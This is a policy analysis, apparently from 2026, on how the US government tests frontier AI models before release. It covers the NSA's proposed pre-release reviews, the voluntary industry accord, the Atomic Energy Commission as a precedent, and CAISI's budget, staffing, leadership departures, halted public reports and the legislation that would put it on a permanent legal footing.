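| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Risks reviewed | Advanced cyber capabilities | Serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Timing | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after substantial changes |
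| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| After a bad result | No stated consequence | Deployment generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | Not addressed | The developer may deploy the model |

The bill would settle the question of access. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer says the aim is to deploy AI safely, not to stop it. He has also argued that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair objection to relying on ordinary private evaluators for weapons tests, but it applies less to FFRDCs, which already do classified work and which the bill could use to supplement the NSA.

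It would give the NSA even more authority than the order does, because the NSA would both examine the model and make the recommendations on which deployment generally depends. The Commerce Department's rules could partly separate standard-setting from testing by defining covered models, dangerous capabilities and acceptable recommendations in advance. Without such rules, a developer might have to accept a recommendation without being able to read the classified basis for it. Allowing appeals to a court or a panel with security clearances would reduce this problem.

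Late reviews might be the more common failure. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Mythos 5.1 by three weeks. A developer that released a covered model every three weeks would average about 1.4 reviews under way at once if each took 30 days, and almost three if each took 60. Several developers at that pace could overwhelm a small team. Because developers are allowed to deploy their models when the government misses its deadline, a shortage of reviewers would lead to unreviewed releases. If developers had to wait for the review to finish, the same shortage would block releases indefinitely. It might be better to allow a limited release after the deadline while the review continues.

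The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse when the new Congress begins unless it becomes law first. Gottheimer could then reintroduce it under a friendlier majority. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 seats would still leave them four short.

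### When companies hold every duty

The White House has meanwhile continued its voluntary accord with six developers. In December the developers agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they also promised to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 and to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They aim to have independent board committees meet by the same date to assess compliance.

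iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes the government's side. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October and put under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates federal work with the aim of keeping the United States in the lead. The accord does not require the companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes.

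The companies would therefore write the standards, hire the auditors, receive the results and decide what to do about them. This design gives outsiders less to rely on than any of the four government designs, because a company could keep findings it disliked private. A good auditor might still find serious problems, and a conscientious board might fix them. The government could add a useful check at little cost by asking NIST to review the minimum standards in public.

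### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has previously split up an agency that both promoted and regulated a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power while protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC also made nuclear weapons and ran national laboratories. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the officials who ran its other programs, but the same commissioners still oversaw both groups.

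By the early 1970s the AEC had lost much of its credibility. In 1972 and 1973 it held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a damaged reactor from overheating. Testimony revealed that some experts at the AEC's own laboratories doubted that its safety criteria were adequate. The AEC had also withheld an unfavorable mid-1960s study of severe accidents from the public until 1973. The AEC had the expertise, but its role in promoting nuclear power gave its leaders a reason to play down what the experts said.

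Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over nuclear research, weapons and the development of nuclear power. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

Congress kept testing, standards and enforcement together in the NRC, which writes safety rules, licenses reactors, inspects them and can fine their operators. The 1974 law also gave the NRC a research office and told other agencies to help with the research it needed, so that it could check the industry's claims without promoting the industry. The precedent therefore supports keeping the job of promoting the industry away from an AI regulator, but it does not support having the regulator leave all testing to others.

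Separating regulation from promotion did not solve the problem at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the AEC. Political pressure can also bring promotion back. For example, a 2024 law required the NRC to add to its mission statement that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

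The comparison with the AEC only partly fits CAISI. The AEC could let an unsafe reactor operate, but CAISI cannot license anything, so its conflict of interest mainly threatens the quality of public information. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would be much more like the AEC, because it would promote AI companies, license their verifiers and decide whether to suspend their models. Congress could instead give the licensing and suspension powers to an independent commission, whose members the president could not easily replace after an unwelcome decision. The NSA has a different conflict because it wants to use the models, and an outside assessor would address that better than a law modeled on the 1974 act.

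Dividing an AI agency would also be harder in one respect than dividing the AEC. The AEC had large laboratories and thousands of specialists, so both of its successors began with expertise. CAISI is tiny, and splitting its testers between two offices could leave neither able to examine a frontier model. But its duty to oppose foreign regulation is work for trade officials and lawyers, and the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration already employs people who do it. Moving that duty there would remove CAISI's most obvious conflict without reducing its testing staff.

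## Staff, money, access and independence

Moving its trade work elsewhere would leave CAISI with the same small budget, which Congress has held at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. A body that verifies safety claims needs technical staff (some with security clearances), computing power and secure rooms. It also needs early access to models, in versions without safeguards. Outsiders benefit only if it can publish its findings, and a center that may lose its director within a week will find it hard to publish unwelcome ones.

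### What the budget figures include

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Congress set aside that sum for the center, though Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as "up to" $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger center, puts the operating budget at $15 million. The difference may come from transfers from other programs or money left over from earlier years, which an operating budget can include.

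*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's blog for grant seekers, describes the $10 million as funding for staff, facilities and evaluations, and as one of two pools in a $55 million allocation. A company blog is a weak source for a federal budget, but if the post is right, the center's figure leaves out most of NIST's spending on AI.

UK AISI's website gave its budget in 2025 as £66 million a year, or roughly $87 million. The Associated Press puts the American center's funding at one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the center's funding. They probably differ because they used different figures for the center, since $87 million is between eight and nine times $10 million but a little under six times $15 million.

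| Body | Annual budget | Staff | What to bear in mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | $10 million appropriated, or $15 million in operating budget | Less than a third of UK AISI's, according to Transformer | Other agencies pay the experts they lend to the center |
| UK AISI | £66 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Covers research and grants as well as tests of new models |
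| EU AI Office | No separate figure comparable with the other two | More than 125 (2025) | Includes lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI |

Staff figures are even harder to compare than budgets. CAISI has about 30 people if Transformer's ratio refers to UK AISI's technical staff, and could have more if the ratio refers to everyone at UK AISI. The European Commission pays most of the AI Office's employees from its general staff budget, and only some of them examine frontier models.

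The British institute has also produced more public results for its funding. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention. But OpenAI credited it with two in 2025, so developers are willing to name it when it finds something.

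### How many testers would be enough?

A rough estimate shows what $10 million can buy. Suppose that five developers each release six models a year, and that the government tests every model in three risk areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, and the behavior of agents. That makes

5 × 6 × 3 = 90 tests a year.

If each test takes 12 person-weeks and a tester works 46 weeks a year, the center needs

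90 × 12 / 46 ≈ 23.5 full-time testers.

This covers nothing except testing. Research, standards work, management and repeat tests after a developer fixes a fault would all take more people.

| Scenario | Full-time testers |
| --- | --- |
| 90 tests, all in-house | 23.5 |
| Releases double to 60 a year | 47.0 |
| Partners run half of the 90 tests, with no supervision | 11.7 |
| Partners run half, and the center spends 2 person-weeks supervising each of their tests | 13.7 |
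| Releases double, and partners run half with the same supervision | 27.4 |
| 90 tests in-house, and half need a retest of 6 person-weeks | 29.3 |

The least certain assumption is that each test takes 12 person-weeks. An automated set of chemistry questions might take two, while an uplift trial with human volunteers could take fifty. The number of testers needed changes in proportion, so at 24 person-weeks a test the first scenario would need 47. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements, although one evaluation may cover several risk areas.

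Annual averages also hide busy periods. Suppose the center has three weeks to test each model, the interval between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each risk area then takes four people for three weeks, so each model takes 12 people. A team of 24 could handle two models at once if nobody was on leave. With 30 releases a year arriving at random, an average of 1.7 models would be in testing, but there would be three or more about a quarter of the time. Even a team of 36, 50% larger than the average requires, would be too small about 10% of the time. In those weeks, the center could skip some tests or deliver the results after release, and it should say publicly which it did.

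If each tester costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, 23.5 testers cost about $7 million. That would leave $3 million of the center's appropriation for everything else, and one good uplift trial could use most of it. In the earlier example, narrowing the result to plus or minus 5 percentage points took about 460 people in each group. Paying 920 people $50 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $1.84 million.

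People who want a larger center give larger estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded version that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill on the center, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, but he conceded in committee that nobody could yet know the exact amount. The first scenario alone doesn't justify $100 million, but a center that built its own test networks, ran uplift trials and did classified work could easily spend that much.

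### Recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at a House hearing in July that the center would benefit from more resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he said people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty."

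Tours of duty bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, but people on short tours can spend much of their time waiting for clearance to do classified work. If a security clearance takes eight months, someone on a two-year tour cannot see the most sensitive material for the first third of it. Testers who plan to return to a developer also have a reason to avoid displeasing a future employer. The center could reduce both problems by starting clearances before people arrive and barring temporary staff from testing the models of companies they recently left or plan to join.

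NIST further narrows the center's hiring pool by requiring employees to be US citizens and to work in person at offices in Washington and San Francisco. The citizenship rule is sensible for classified work, but it also excludes many researchers at American universities from designing statistics for public benchmarks, so that work is well suited to outside partners.

### Computing power, secure rooms and transcripts

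Testing a model takes less computing power than training one, but the cost is no longer trivial. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated corporate network. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $1,000. Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 attempts, or up to $100,000 for one model on one network. A developer might waive the charge, but the precision of the tester's results would then depend on the company it was testing.

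Reading the results takes time too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An attempt that uses a hundred million tokens involves about 75 million words, which would take one person 5,000 hours to read. Much of that is text the model has reread, but even if only 1% were new, reading it would take 50 hours. Testers have to rely on samples and on software that picks out suspicious passages, and somebody has to check that the software doesn't miss any.

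Classified tests need computers in guarded rooms with no connection to ordinary networks, but a frontier model normally runs in the company's own data center or a commercial cloud. Either the company installs a copy on government machines or the agency gets access to an approved secure cloud. Few companies would hand over a copy without strong protection against theft, which is one reason the Federation of American Scientists' estimate includes dedicated high-security computing facilities.

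### What partners can do, and what they can't

Universities can develop benchmarks, recruit volunteers for uplift trials and grade answers independently of the government. Contractors can build simulated networks and run routine tests. Federally funded research centers and the Energy Department's laboratories can also do classified work, and one proposal would use the research centers to check the NSA's assessments. Other agencies can apply the center's methods to systems they buy. NIST has announced a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support AI evaluation at that agency.

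CAISSI can't pay its partners under a CRADA, so a university has to cover its staff's time from a grant or its own budget. A broader discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would set up testbeds with the national laboratories, but Commerce would generally have to reimburse the laboratories, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Partners also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the private verifiers the FRONTIER Act would need. Sending half the tests to partners would save the center money on salaries, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists in the country.

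Some decisions have to stay with federal officials. US law calls a task "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform it. In AI testing, these tasks would plausibly include:

- choosing which models to test first
- signing agreements with developers
- setting an official threshold for a dangerous capability
- approving the government's finding
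- deciding what to classify and what to publish

The same discussion draft would require contractors, consultants and fellows who do AI work for an agency to certify that they won't perform such functions. The certification is useful, but a contractor can still influence a decision that an official makes. If an official signs a report whose tests, analysis and wording all came from one company, the government's approval adds little.

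The center would therefore have to keep doing some testing itself. Repeating one in five of the 45 tests that partners run would take about 2.3 full-time testers, on top of the 13.7 in the table. Those testers would learn which partners do careful work and notice when a method stopped working. The FAA's trouble with Boeing began partly because the agency no longer knew enough to ask the right questions.

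### Two directors leave

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he held the job for only four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. The article also cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

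The department gave a milder account, which Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*. The department said it selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

Burns's past work at Anthropic was a legitimate concern, because the director of a testing center shouldn't favor a former employer. But he had given up his shares, and a deputy could have made any decisions about Anthropic. If having worked for a frontier developer disqualifies a candidate, the government loses many of the people who know the systems best. And if the objection was to Anthropic in particular, because it had quarreled with the administration, other staff would reasonably conclude that their findings about the company could affect their careers.

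Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna first says Fall resigned and later cites reports that the White House ousted him (Khanna, 2026). The news reports on Fall's departure call it a resignation, so it is weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's departure.

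According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*, Fall was the third head the center had lost in about a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as interim head and was still doing both jobs in November. An acting head can keep tests running, but has a harder time promising a developer that an agreement's terms will last or resisting a request from the White House.

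### The halt in public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, connects the decision to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

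Security is a good reason to withhold details such as a working attack or the missing step in a synthesis, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score. UK AISI had published Claude Mythos Preview's success rates on its simulated networks in April and May without publishing attack instructions. The other reason was temporary. The administration said it had finished the order's testing framework by 1 August, though it kept the framework secret. In November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

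That description is a little too broad. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and Khanna's letter cites a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that CAISI and UK AISI published that month. So the halt either had exceptions or applied mainly to American models. CAISI had published so little about American models before June that its website alone isn't enough to tell which.

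Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not object to the NSA's new role and wanted the agency to work with the center.

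Khanna, a Democrat, wrote on 13 August to ask why the White House had blocked the reports and why the center had removed documents about its agreements with technology companies. He asked for answers by 1 September. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate."

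The instruction to publish "as appropriate" gave the center little protection, because it let a superior decide that publication was never appropriate. A firmer rule would require the center to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of finishing a test, unless its director gave Congress a written reason for withholding it. The summary could leave out the questions and the dangerous answers but would still give the model, the version, the risk area and the result.

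Requiring public reports might lead some developers to share less, because they now share models on the understanding that results stay confidential. The center could give them time to fix a flaw before publishing it, as software researchers commonly do. But if a company will cooperate only if the results are never made public, the test can help improve its product but won't verify any of its public claims.

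### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press's account of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. The article doesn't name the White House office involved, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It is therefore unclear whether staff were to send finished reports, ask permission to start tests or only attend meetings.

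Critics see the arrangement as political interference, and the events of April and June make their fear of softened findings plausible. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy and pays less attention to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Others think a closer connection could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It needed both, and its independence would have no effect if nobody consulted it. The June executive order gave the classified hacking benchmark to three other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and NDTV notes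 that the center was not on the list of participants.

A testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. UK AISI has continued to publish test results, including some about its own containment failure.

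Reporting to the White House could bring the center both more money and influence and more interference, since an office that listens to the center may also expect a say in what it writes. There is somewhat more evidence for interference, because officials had already stopped reports and removed a director, while the extra money and influence were still only hopes in November. Publishing a result that embarrassed a large American company or the administration would weaken the case for interference. In the meantime, it would help to put the reporting line in writing. The document could let the White House receive findings and comment on them, require the comments to be kept on file, and leave the wording to the center.

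### What the House bill would settle

The center has no permanent basis in law. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its list of duties in 2025, and a commerce secretary could shorten the list or close the center without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a permanent legal basis, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

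| Subject | What the committee's text would fix in law | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | A center within NIST | Whether it survives after five years, when the section expires |
| Director | An appointment within three months of enactment | Length of term, grounds for dismissal, deadline for filling a later vacancy |
| Money | Authorization of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | How much Congress actually appropriates |
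| Staff | Power to hire up to 15 technical experts at special rates of pay | How to fill the other posts |
| Access | A process for voluntary agreements, including classified tests | What happens when a developer refuses |
| Publication | Permission for the director to publish evaluations | Any duty to publish them |
| White House | A seat in interagency work on AI policy, and the right to send findings directly to the National Security Council | Whether officials may edit or block findings |

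A basis in law would make the center harder to abolish quietly, but it would do less to protect the people who run it. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's head, would appoint the director, and nothing in the text would prevent another tenure as short as Burns's four days. A fixed term of four or five years, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would make a quick removal harder, although presidents have recently challenged such limits in court.

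An authorization caps what Congress may later provide but supplies no money itself. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that might delay the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted the cap on specially paid experts.

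The bill would allow only those 15 experts to earn up to the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000. The first scenario in the staffing estimate needs 23 or 24 testers, so at least eight would receive ordinary federal pay, which generally stops just below $200,000. If releases doubled, at least 32 would. Even the higher salary is well below what a frontier developer can offer.

The confidentiality clause could weaken the center's power to publish. Information that a developer provides would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could make it public only with the developer's consent. The clause clearly covers internal documents, but it is less clear whether it covers test results. A developer might argue that its unreleased model's answers are information it provided, and ask the center to withhold them. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that scores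 and conclusions the government produces belong to the government.

The same clause bars federal, state and local governments from using a developer's information to regulate its activity. This should make companies more willing to share, much as pilots report more to NASA than to the agency that licenses them. But if a test revealed that a company had broken its own safety rules, a regulator would have to get the evidence another way. The bill also requires the director to consult AI developers before publishing standards or guidelines, but doesn't require consulting independent evaluators or the people a dangerous model might harm.

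The bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. The broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would provide more money, giving the center $100 million a year for 2027–2029 and the power to charge fees to large developers and licensed verifiers. Fees would make the center less dependent on annual appropriations, and therefore on the support of whoever controls Congress and the White House. But they could make it dependent on the industry if companies could negotiate the fees or pay only for the tests they wanted. If Congress set the rate by law and charged every large developer whether or not the center tested its models, no company could threaten to withdraw its money.
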